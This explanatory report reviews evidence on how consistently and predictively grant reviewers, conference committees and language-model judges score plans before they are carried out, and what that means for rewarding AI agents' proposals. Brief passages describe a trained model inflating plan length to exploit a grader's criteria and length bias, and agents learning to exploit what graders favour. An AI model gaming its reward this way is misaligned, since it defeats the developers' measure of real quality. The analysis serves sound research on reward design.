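# How well can evaluators judge plans before they are carried out, and what this means for rewarding AI agents' proposals

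## What does it mean to judge a plan before it is carried out?

Many decisions in research and business depend on judging a proposal before anyone has acted on it. Funding agencies score grant applications, and investors judge pitches from new companies. AI developers have begun to score proposals written by AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools over many steps. Some developers also use the scores to train the agents to write proposals that score well. How much to trust this practice depends on how accurate the scores are.

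Suppose a company asks an agent to make an image classifier more accurate, and the agent proposes ten experiments, such as adding training data, using a larger network, or changing how the network learns. Each experiment takes a day on the company's only free processor, and the company has one day, so a person or a model has to choose which one to run.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that judges plans before they are carried out. An agent drafts candidate solutions to a machine learning problem, 15 at a time. A language model then compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner is run.

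Each of the ten proposals is a plan, a description of work that nobody has done yet. Grant applications and business pitches are plans too. The grader is the person or model that scores a plan. Execution means carrying the plan out, and the result is what people can then observe, such as the classifier's accuracy, the findings of a trial or a company's revenue.

### Sound, likely to work, worth doing

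"Score this plan" is an ambiguous request. A grader may take it to mean judging whether the plan's method is sound, whether the plan will work, or whether it is worth doing. The answers often differ. An experiment with proper controls and plenty of data can be sound and still show that a new learning method makes no difference. A tweak that reliably adds a hundredth of a percentage point will work, but it is hardly worth doing if the company has only one day available.

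The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, has reviewers make some of these judgments separately. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which has covered most of its research grants since January 2025, reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for importance and another for rigor and feasibility. They also judge whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient, but don't score them. The University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* summarizes the two scored factors as "Should it be done?" and "Can it be done well?" Neither score is quite a prediction of whether the hypothesis will turn out to be true. Reviewers make forecasts mainly in the overall impact score, which combines all these judgments into an estimate of how likely the project is to have a strong and lasting influence on its field.

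Combining different judgments of a plan can mislead, because a plan can improve in one respect and get worse in another. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked machine learning experts to compare research plans that a language model wrote before and after training. The experts favored the trained model's plans for soundness in 72.5% of comparisons, but for feasibility in only 36.4%. They also expected the trained model's plans to lead to better outcomes, but nobody carried out the plans to test that forecast.

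### Reliability and predictive validity

Suppose two graders score the ten experiments separately, and one puts the larger network first while the other puts it ninth. We can tell that at least one of them is badly wrong without running any of the experiments. Inter-rater reliability measures this kind of consistency as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the plans rather than between the graders. Researchers sometimes also measure test-retest reliability, the consistency of one grader over time, as *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* explains. Predictive validity is the correlation between scores given before execution and results measured after it. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between scores and results, and 0 means no linear relationship.

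*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the grader to a thermometer. A thermometer is still usable if two readings of the same body temperature, taken moments apart, differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason.

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, derive it from a simple model in which every score is the plan's underlying quality plus an independent error. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for a single rater

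ICC₁ = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3, the ICC is 0.25, and three quarters of the variation in the scores comes from error. An ICC of 0.25 is realistic for grant review. Hesselberg and colleagues found single-reviewer ICCs between 0.18 and 0.29 at four Norwegian funders.

Averaging helps. The mean of k independent scores has only 1/k of the error variance, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

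ICCₖ = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁).

With an ICC₁ of 0.25, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 0.50, and it takes nine graders to reach 0.75, which researchers conventionally call good. The formula assumes that graders err independently. That may be nearly true of nine people from different laboratories, but it is probably not true of nine queries to one language model, because a misconception from its training can appear in all nine answers.

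Reliability limits predictive validity because the error in a score doesn't help predict results. In Bartoš and Martinková's model, the correlation between the graders' average score and the underlying quality equals the square root of ICCₖ. In the example, that is 0.5 for one grader, 0.71 for three and 0.87 for nine. If the underlying quality correlates at 0.6 with how experiments turn out, one grader's scores will correlate with results at only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The correlation rises to 0.42 with three graders and 0.52 with nine, but adding more graders can't raise it above 0.6.

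Errors in the results themselves lower the correlation further. Training the same network twice with different random starting values gives slightly different accuracy. For this reason, Foster and colleagues excluded pairs with nearly equal results when they tested their graders on pairs of finished experiments.

High reliability, however, guarantees very little, because "quality" in the model is just whatever the graders' scores have in common. Ten graders who all like long plans will agree with one another, but their agreement isn't evidence that long plans get better results. Bartoš and Martinková therefore treat the error rates they calculate from reliability as a lower bound. A selection procedure will make more mistakes than that if the graders are measuring the wrong thing.

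The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare a language model's scores with a human reviewer's. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.25, even a model that measured quality perfectly would correlate with that reviewer at only 0.5. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about grants, where low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any other measure can match their scores. A low correlation with one reviewer is therefore poor evidence that the model grades badly.

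### Range restriction

Measuring predictive validity requires results, which usually exist only for the plans that graders liked. University admissions has the same problem. In *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, only 22.7% of the applicants enrolled and produced outcome data, and a correlation among those students alone is a poor estimate of how well the admissions test sorts all applicants.

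Looking only at the top scorers on a test can greatly weaken the correlation between their scores and later outcomes. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a screening test for trainee pilots developed by the psychologist Thorndike. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training, but among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test was as good as before, but these trainees had nearly the same scores, while the other factors that decide whether someone finishes training varied as much as ever.

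The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who were admitted, according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*. Statisticians can estimate the correlation across all applicants from the correlation among those admitted, but the formula they use needs to match how people were selected. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct restriction, where people are selected on the score itself, from indirect restriction, where they are selected on another variable related to the score or the outcome.

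Grant funding is a messier case. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 NIH applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded ones had scores in the best 30 percentiles. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone. These were not a random sample, because NIH's institutes picked them for apparent merit. The institutes also negotiated changes before funding applications, so scientists often carried out a slightly different plan from the one reviewers had scored.

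The ICC is also lower when the proposals in a pool are similar in quality, because the variance in quality shrinks while the error stays the same. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the smallest point differences between reviewers and also the lowest ICC, 0.18. Its applications had received very similar scores. An agent choosing among ten of its own ideas may face the same difficulty, because ideas from one source tend to be similar.

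Machine learning researchers can execute every plan, an option funders rarely have. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 solutions that agents had already run and tested whether language models could tell which of two had done better from the code, the task and a description of the data. Having results for both weak and strong solutions lets researchers avoid the worst of the problem.

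### Noise and bias

A grader's errors can include noise, which is scatter that averages out over many judgments, and bias, which leans the same way each time and so does not average out. *Precision in the Face of Noise* uses a formula from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book on noise, in which the mean squared error of a set of judgments equals bias squared plus noise squared. If a grader overrates plans by 2 points on average, with a scatter of 3 points, the mean squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. Averaging the scores of nine independent graders of this kind cuts the noise term from 9 to 1 but leaves the bias term at 4.

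When a grader is choosing among ten experiments, the harmful biases are those that favor some plans over others for reasons unrelated to how they will turn out, such as length, confident wording or a fashionable method. Adding 2 points to every plan's score does not change which one wins. Graders can all share the same harmful biases, so a high ICC does not rule them out.

### How a score trains an agent

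So far we have used the score only to pick an experiment, but reinforcement learning uses it to change the agent. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a grader or a program gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the lower-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with a new task.

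DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a widely used variant, called group relative policy optimization. For each question the model writes 16 answers. Each answer's reward r becomes an "advantage":

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Other terms in the formula limit the size of each adjustment and keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on about 5.3 million scored answers, over 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step.

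Goel and colleagues apply the same method to research plans, in groups of eight. If all eight plans are equally good but a noisy grader gives four of them 0.5 and the other four 0.7, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 that reflected real differences would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation puts small accidental gaps and large real ones on the same scale. Over thousands of groups, the random errors mostly cancel out, though they slow learning. A bias does not cancel out because it pushes in the same direction every time. Goel and colleagues saw this in early experiments, when their model's plans grew much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on more of the grader's criteria, and language models used as judges tend to favor length anyway. They responded by setting a limit of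 750 words.

Rewards differ in what the grader looks at. An outcome reward is based on the measured result of execution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's main reward was of this kind, given when its final answer matched the known solution or its code passed the tests. A process reward is based on individual steps or on how the work was done. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) gives one reason to use process rewards in mathematics, which is that models sometimes reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and a check of the answer alone still rewards them. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and using process feedback elsewhere.

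A plan-level reward is based on the plan alone, before it is carried out. Goel and colleagues had a language model extract ten requirements for each research goal from a published paper. A second model judged which requirements the plan satisfied, and the reward was the fraction satisfied, minus a penalty for breaking the format. This differs from a process reward, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve judging the quality of text. The written steps in a mathematics problem are the work being judged, whereas a research plan describes work that hasn't been done, and the agent receives its reward whether or not the planned steps would succeed.

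A reward based on predicted results is still a reward for the plan, because there is no actual result to measure until the plan is carried out. For example, the system in *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a program would print, including error messages, and runs the program when its confidence is low.

### Why reward plans at all

An outcome reward is usually the obvious choice where execution is quick and safe, but execution is often neither. Zheng and colleagues report that a single run can take up to nine hours on MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions for agents, and Foster and colleagues mention evaluations that take days. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had needed nine hours, one machine would have taken about 5,500 years. Shorter training and more machines would reduce that time, but the total computation would still be large.

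In medicine, testing plans raises problems beyond money. Goel and colleagues point out that nobody can build a faithful simulator of most medical research, and that trial and error in the real world raises ethical problems, especially early in training, when many of the agent's plans are bad. Other work can't be repeated. For example, a founder can't start the same company eight times in the same market to see which plan was best. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a related difficulty, that a research plan has no answer key, and like Goel and colleagues it uses criteria drawn from papers. Goel and colleagues accept that scores based on these criteria are imperfect, but argue that they only need to be "directionally correct" for training.

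For decades, funders and investors have been testing, mostly without meaning to, whether plans that score higher turn out better. Their records are relevant because an informed judge of AI agents' proposals has much the same task, which is to read a proposal and guess how work that hasn't happened will go. The records are also plentiful, and Hesselberg and colleagues alone had 134,991 reviews to work with. Human experts also remain the standard against which developers check their automated graders.

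The analogy is weaker on the applicant's side. Human reviewers see who is applying, and a good record may raise both the score and the odds of success. The applicant also has to do the work and live with the result, a stake that an agent rewarded before execution doesn't have. The most important difference is that scientists learn what panels like slowly, from a handful of decisions, while an agent can be trained on millions of scores. NIH (2025) now accepts at most six applications per investigator per year, a limit it introduced after finding that AI tools had let some investigators submit more than 40 in one round. Correlations from human review describe scores that applicants have had little chance to exploit, so they probably overstate how well the same scores would predict success after an agent had trained against them for a long time.

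## How often do reviewers agree about the same proposal?

At most research funders, the scores that two reviewers give the same application correlate at only about 0.2 to 0.4. The broadest recent evidence is Hesselberg and colleagues' September 2026 study of four Norwegian funders. It is a registered report, so the journal approved the questions and methods before the team ran its analysis. Between 2013 and 2024, 6,014 reviewers wrote 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications, scoring them from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). The team analyzed 89,284 of these reviews, after removing incomplete records and applications that lacked a second review of the same type.

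The paper reports ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of all the reviews of an application. Applications received 3.5 to 4.7 reviews on average, depending on the funder. The ICC for a single reviewer was only 0.18 to 0.29, so the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

### Where the disagreement comes from

To find out why reviewers disagree, Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each score was from the average score for that application. If three reviewers give a 4, a 5 and a 6, the distances are 1, 0 and 1. The average distance in the study was 0.57 points. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in these distances, differences between applications for 24.1%, and differences between funders for 17.0%. Another 55.2% was unexplained.

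These percentages describe variation in how much reviewers disagree, so the 24.1% means that some applications divide their reviewers more than others do, not that an application's quality explains a quarter of its score. The 24.1% is also partly an effect of the arithmetic. When an application has two reviewers, both are always the same distance from their average, so their distances match even if the application is no more ambiguous than any other. The funder share is misleading too, because it comes almost entirely from the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers in the analysis. Without that funder, the share falls to 0.5%.

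Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* distinguishes three types of noise that help explain disagreement between graders. Level noise arises because some graders tend to score everything higher or lower than their colleagues do. Pattern noise depends on the pairing of grader and plan, as one engineer may be hard on proposals to collect more data while another is hard on proposals to enlarge the network. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores one grader would give the same plan on two different days.

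The 3.1% suggests that there is little level noise, although distance from the average is not very sensitive to it. If a reviewer's scores scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reviewer becomes half a point harsher on everything, the average distance grows by only about 12%, because the harshness also pulls some overly generous scores back toward the average. A more direct check also suggests that there is little level noise. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the scores to remove each reviewer's general leniency or strictness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%.

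Most of the disagreement must therefore be pattern noise and occasion noise. The Norwegian data can't separate the two, because that would require each reviewer to score the same application more than once. Either way, a funder would gain little by replacing its harshest reviewers or correcting for their harshness, and Hesselberg and colleagues expect little from reviewer training alone. Averaging more independent reviews still helps, because it reduces all three types of noise.

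Few of the other factors the team examined made much difference, and only 4 of its 15 predictions proved correct. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more, although the team had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice more of the issues that informed people disagree about, or they may have received the more complex applications. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed about 6% less.

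### Other funders

The Norwegian figures are typical. In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an experiment with 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The reliability of one reviewer's score ranged from about 0.17 to 0.37. A second group of qualified reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of NSF's decisions. If a funder accepts half of its proposals, a second decision by coin toss would reverse half of the first decisions, so a quarter is midway between chance and perfect agreement. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and its investigator, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

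Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, found an ICC of 0.26 for one reviewer across 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. It ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. In their statistical model, the humanities had a higher ICC than the natural sciences because the variance between proposals was more than twice as large, at about 81 against 36. Reviewers' scores for the same proposal were somewhat further apart in the humanities (the error variance was larger), which may be why Hesselberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement in points, found the most disagreement there.

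The Marie Curie Actions, an EU program that funds researchers' training and mobility, are probably less of an exception than they look. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) studied 24,897 proposals with three reviewers each and reported high agreement, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.67. This is almost certainly the reliability of the three reviewers' average score. Different reviewers' scores on the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37, and combining the criteria gives a correlation of about 0.4 between two reviewers' total scores. The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average from that of a single score, gives 0.67 for three reviewers when the reliability of one is 0.4.

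Pina and colleagues also reported that reviewers typically deviated from their average by 5.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This shows less agreement than the scale suggests, because most proposals scored well and the final scores had a standard deviation of only 11 points. The average deviation at the Norwegian funders was also about half the standard deviation of the scores.

In the same data, one reviewer's scores on different criteria correlated at 0.56 to 0.74, far more strongly than different reviewers' scores on the same criterion. Pina and colleagues concluded that reviewers form an overall opinion of a proposal and score each criterion to fit it. If so, five criterion scores from one grader provide little more information than a single overall score.

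### Can reviewers tell good proposals apart?

The lowest estimate of agreement comes from an experiment by Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), reported in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had scientists re-review 25 applications that NIH had funded on the first or second attempt. From 83 ratings, they estimated a reliability of zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.14. They concluded that the outcome of a review depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

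In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier explains that each reviewer's scores were consistently related to the strengths and weaknesses they listed. But reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score, so the same list could get a good score from one reviewer and a mediocre one from another.

Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it didn't make different panels agree with each other. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports results from mock panels using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same application.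 Agreement within a panel after a meeting is therefore poor evidence that the panel's score is reliable.

A larger experiment also found low agreement. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analyzed reviews by 412 scientists of 48 applications for the R01, NIH's main research grant. Each application had about 26 reviewers, far more than usual. NIH had funded half of the applications on the first attempt. The other half were the original, rejected versions of applications that NIH funded later. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and it took 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer.

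Reviewers in this experiment agreed most about the investigator, where agreement among three reviewers was 0.29 to 0.35. Reaching 0.5 on the significance of the research required 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suggest that counting someone's papers and grants is easier than judging an idea. Graders comparing plans from a single AI agent can't rely on this source of agreement, because the agent's track record is the same for every plan.

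Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that such results don't prove peer review is arbitrary. The 25 applications in Pier and colleagues' experiment were all good enough for NIH to fund, and this restricted range of quality would have lowered the ICC. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual statistical methods can also estimate the ICC as exactly zero when its true value is higher.

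Erosheva and colleagues showed how much the range of quality matters, using scores for 2,076 applications to NIH and 72 evaluated by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs peer review for other organizations. Across applications of every quality, the ICC for one reviewer was 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at AIBS. They then estimated the ICC for only the best-scoring applications. It fell to zero when they kept less than the top 69% at NIH or less than the top 74% at AIBS. Reviewers could separate weak applications from the rest, but their scores showed little agreement about which of the others were best.

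This method exaggerates the effect, however, because Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to select the top applications and to measure agreement about them. The cutoff narrows the range of average scores, including the variation due to luck, while reviewers still differ as much as before on each application. In the experiment by Pier and colleagues, new reviewers scored applications that other people had selected.

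A rough calculation gives the ICC to expect in that case. Suppose quality and errors are normally distributed, one reviewer's ICC is 0.34, and a funder picks the top 18% of applications by the average of three scores. The variance in quality among the selected applications is then about half that of the whole pool. If new reviewers make errors of the same size as before, their ICC should be about 0.21. This is above the upper limit of 0.14 that Pier and colleagues reported, so range restriction probably explains much of their result but not all of it. The expected ICC could be lower than 0.21, though, because real applications may be more closely bunched at the top than in a normal distribution.

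The table orders the estimates by how wide a range of proposals they cover. The Australian figures come from earlier studies that Erosheva and colleagues list. The one-reviewer values for the Marie Curie Actions and for Forscher and colleagues come from the calculations above.

| Proposals covered | Funder or reviewing body | One reviewer | Average of several (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all | Marie Curie Actions (Pina and colleagues) | about 0.40 | 0.67 (3) |
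| All or nearly all | AIBS (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.64 (3) |
| All or nearly all | NIH (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) |
| All or nearly all | Austrian Science Fund (Mutz and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) |
| All or nearly all | Four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3.5–4.7) |
| Top 78% | Australian Research Council | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) |
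| Funded at once or later | NIH (Forscher and colleagues) | about 0.08 | 0.20 (3) |
| Funded | NIH (Pier and colleagues) | 0.00 | 0.00 (3) |

The full-range values of 0.2 to 0.4 apply when reviewers are screening bad plans out of a mixed pool. When they are choosing among plans that have already passed a screen, their agreement is probably nearer 0.1 or 0.2. Erosheva and colleagues point out that NIH asks reviewers to score applications against the whole range of submissions, and that reviewers might distinguish good proposals better if asked to compare only those.

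### Weak proposals, and the same reviewer two weeks later

In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024), Karen Schmaling and Stephen Gallo had 605 experienced reviewers each score two short summaries of NIH-style applications. One summary described an outstanding application without weaknesses, and the other described an application with a weakness in the scientific approach, the investigator, or both. They gave each an overall score and five criterion scores, from 1 (best) to 9.

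The reported ICC was 0.61 for the flawless summary and between 0.26 and 0.28 for the flawed ones. These values are not comparable with those in the table, because each is calculated from the six scores of a single summary and so cannot measure whether reviewers agree about differences between proposals. Schmaling and Gallo treated reviewers as the random factor and the six scores as the fixed one, so the ICC is high when each reviewer gives similar scores on all six but some reviewers are more generous than others.

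The averages confirm this reading. On the flawless summary, the six average scores ranged only from 1.5 to 2.3, while reviewers differed from one another with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the ICC measured agreement about which criteria were strongest, it would be below 0.1 instead of 0.61. A flaw in one area of a summary tends to worsen the score for that area, so adding the flaw itself causes some of the drop in the ICC.

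The scores are better evidence that reviewers disagree more about flawed work. 55% of reviewers chose the most common overall score for the flawless summary, compared with 39% when the investigator was the weak point, 30% when the approach was, and 29% when both were. Some of this difference may come from the scale, because scores near 1 have little room to spread. Pina and colleagues also found that reviewers' scores differed by more points on lower-scoring proposals.

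*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, even though their scores differed more on the poorer applications. The study used a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with a funding threshold of 2.0. Two reviewers who give a 3 and a 4 differ by a whole point, but both would reject the application. Two who give a 1.8 and a 2.2 differ by less but disagree about whether to fund it. This helps reconcile the larger score gaps on poorer applications with the evidence that reviewers are better at recognizing bad proposals.

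Schmaling and Gallo also tested whether reviewers agree with themselves by having 83 of them score the same summaries again two weeks later. The second round used verbal labels instead of numbers so that reviewers would be less likely to recall their earlier answers. For the overall score on the flawless summary, the test-retest ICC was 0.61. This ICC measures whether reviewers who were harsher than others the first time were harsher again, so 39% of the variation between reviewers was occasion noise.

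Averaged over all six scores, the test-retest ICC was 0.52 for the flawless summary and 0.31 to 0.47 for the flawed ones, so about half to two thirds of the differences between reviewers did not last two weeks. The ICC for the overall score was 0.00 when the approach was weak, but only 26 to 30 people rescored each flawed version, so the individual figures are imprecise. If reviewers are similarly inconsistent with full applications, a good part of the unexplained disagreement in Norway comes from people who would have given a different score on another day.

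### Finished papers

Two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, suggest that grant reviewers disagree mainly for reasons other than uncertainty about how a project will turn out. NeurIPS reviewers also disagree, even though they judge finished papers that include results.

In 2014 the program chairs of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about 26% of these papers. With an acceptance rate of about 22.5%, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it more than half the time. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. The organizers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would be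 different if the conference ran its review again.

If committees' judgments of quality follow a normal distribution, these rates of disagreement correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between two committees. That is about the same as the reliability of three or four grant reviewers' average score. The comparison is loose, because conference committees discuss papers and the pools of work differ. Still, seeing the results doesn't seem to make reviewers agree much more. They have to judge whether a finding is important or new, and knowing how the experiment turned out doesn't make that any harder to disagree about.

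### When disagreement is useful

Disagreement between graders can be informative. Suppose two graders assess a proposal to add training data to the image classifier, and only one notices that the new images overlap with the test set. Their scores would differ because of a serious flaw, which averaging the scores would partly hide. Erosheva and colleagues note that funders may deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, which can lower reliability but lead to better decisions. By the same reasoning, a very high ICC may mean that the graders are too similar to catch one another's mistakes.

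Disagreement is most useful when it would recur with other graders or on another day. If a plan repeatedly divides people who know different things, it probably involves a real uncertainty that someone could investigate before spending money on the plan. We learn little about the plan from a difference that disappears after two weeks, or from one that arises because two people listed the same weaknesses but scored them differently. These cases are hard to tell apart from the scores alone when each plan has only two or three.

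Written comments can help because they show what each grader noticed, but they are not necessarily more consistent than scores. Forscher and colleagues counted words of praise, criticism and other types in the reviews and found that reviewers of the same application showed almost no tendency to use similar language. Word counts are a crude measure, because two reviewers may describe the same flaw in different words.

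Hesselberg and colleagues accept that reviewers can have good reasons to differ, but argue that decisions still need to be stable. If another equally qualified group would probably have reversed a decision, it depended more on the choice of reviewers than on the proposal. This holds whether the reviewers differed because of noise, different expertise, or proposals that were almost equally good.

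## Do grant scores predict what the research achieves?

NIH grants with better review scores produce more papers, citations and patents on average, but the scores barely help predict which of two funded grants will do better. Both findings come from the same data, and the researchers who published them in 2015 and 2016 drew nearly opposite conclusions about peer review.

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the first analysis, which covered 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They measured the reviewers' opinion by the application's percentile score. A score of 10 puts an application in the best 10% of those its panel reviewed, so lower is better. The funded grants had an average score of 14.2,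 with a standard deviation of 10.2.

Li and Agha used a model in which each extra point of score multiplies the expected number of citations by a fixed factor:

expected citations = exp(b × score + other factors).

With no other factors in the model, each point worse in score went with about 2% fewer citations (b = −0.0203), and a score one standard deviation worse went with about 19% fewer.

A gap like this could arise even if reviewers had no insight into the plans. Papers in some fields get more citations than papers in others, and some scientists may get both better scores and more citations because of their reputation. Li and Agha therefore added controls one group at a time. Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, the gap was 20%. Accounting for the investigator's publications cut it to 15%, and accounting for experience, earlier NIH grants, institution, gender and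 ethnicity hardly changed it. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%.

The association was about as strong among investigators who had never held an NIH grant, so reputation is unlikely to explain all of it. Panels were also better at spotting exceptional work than at avoiding poor work. The gap was 22% for papers in the most-cited 0.1%, but scores had no clear relationship with the number of papers in the least-cited 20%.

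### Averages and individual grants

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. They chose this band because NIH by then seldom funded applications with worse scores. Within it, scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations (r² = 0.0078, or a correlation of about 0.09).

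They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half. The AUC was 0.54, where coin tosses would give 0.50. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations, although some of those investigators may have forgotten to acknowledge the grant in their papers.

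These results don't contradict Li and Agha's. In the band that Fang and colleagues studied, each point of score was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference was associated with about 96 fewer. That gap is large relative to the average of 291 citations per grant in Li and Agha's sample, but small relative to the standard deviation of 574. If we compared a thousand grants scored near 5 with a thousand scored near 15, each group's average would be uncertain by only about 18 citations, so the gap would be clear. Between one grant from each group, differences of several hundred citations for other reasons would hide it.

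The narrow band of scores explains very little of the low correlation. Li and Agha also fitted a straight line to all 137,215 grants and found 5.3 fewer citations per point. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of the scores (10.2) and dividing by that of citations (574) again gives about 0.09. The full sample has a wider range of scores but a shallower slope, and the two differences cancel out.

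The few grants cited thousands of times don't alone explain the low correlation. The AUC depends only on whether a grant is in the upper or lower half, so extreme values can't distort it. If scores and outcomes were normally distributed, an AUC of 0.54 would also correspond to a correlation of about 0.09.

To illustrate the weakness of the scores, Fang and colleagues imagine that NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants. They give a grant in the more-cited half a 58% chance of keeping its funding, but their AUC implies only about 53%. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, because they had only whole-number scores and no cutoff divides the grants exactly in half.

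A correlation of 0.09 is still useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects. Choosing the better-scored half of the grants Li and Agha studied would yield roughly 15% more citations per grant than choosing half at random. The correlation is much less useful for choosing between two plans, because the better-scored one would achieve more only about 53% of the time.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) reconciles the two analyses differently, suggesting that panels can recognize the top 2% of applications and the weak ones, but that scores between 2 and 20 contain essentially no signal. The data don't show that. Fang and colleagues found that only grants with scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than every group with worse scores. But with only about 5,000 grants at each percentile, the difference between two neighboring averages is uncertain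 by about 11 citations, which is more than the 9.6-citation difference that a steady slope would produce. Comparisons between neighbors could therefore easily have missed a real decline from 3 to 20. The signal probably does fade further down, since Li and Agha found that the relationship was steepest among the best scores.

### Smaller studies, and one with a different funder

Studies of single NIH institutes have mostly found an even weaker link between scores and results. Fang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of 1,492 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that found no correlation between scores and publications or citations. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) covers 6,873 new grants that the same institute funded between 1980 and 2011. It counted the resulting papers that were cited more often than 90% of papers of the same type, topic and year.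 Better-scored grants produced slightly more of these papers, but the AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Those grants had also received more money, and scores had no association with the number of such papers per million dollars.

Whether to divide a grant's citations by its cost depends on the question. A funder with a fixed budget should care what it gets for its money. But if we want to know whether reviewers can recognize a promising plan, dividing by cost may hide some of their skill. Li and Agha found that the association between scores and citations was unchanged when they accounted for award size. If larger budgets do little to increase citations, dividing by cost mainly makes the better-scored grants look worse because they were more expensive.

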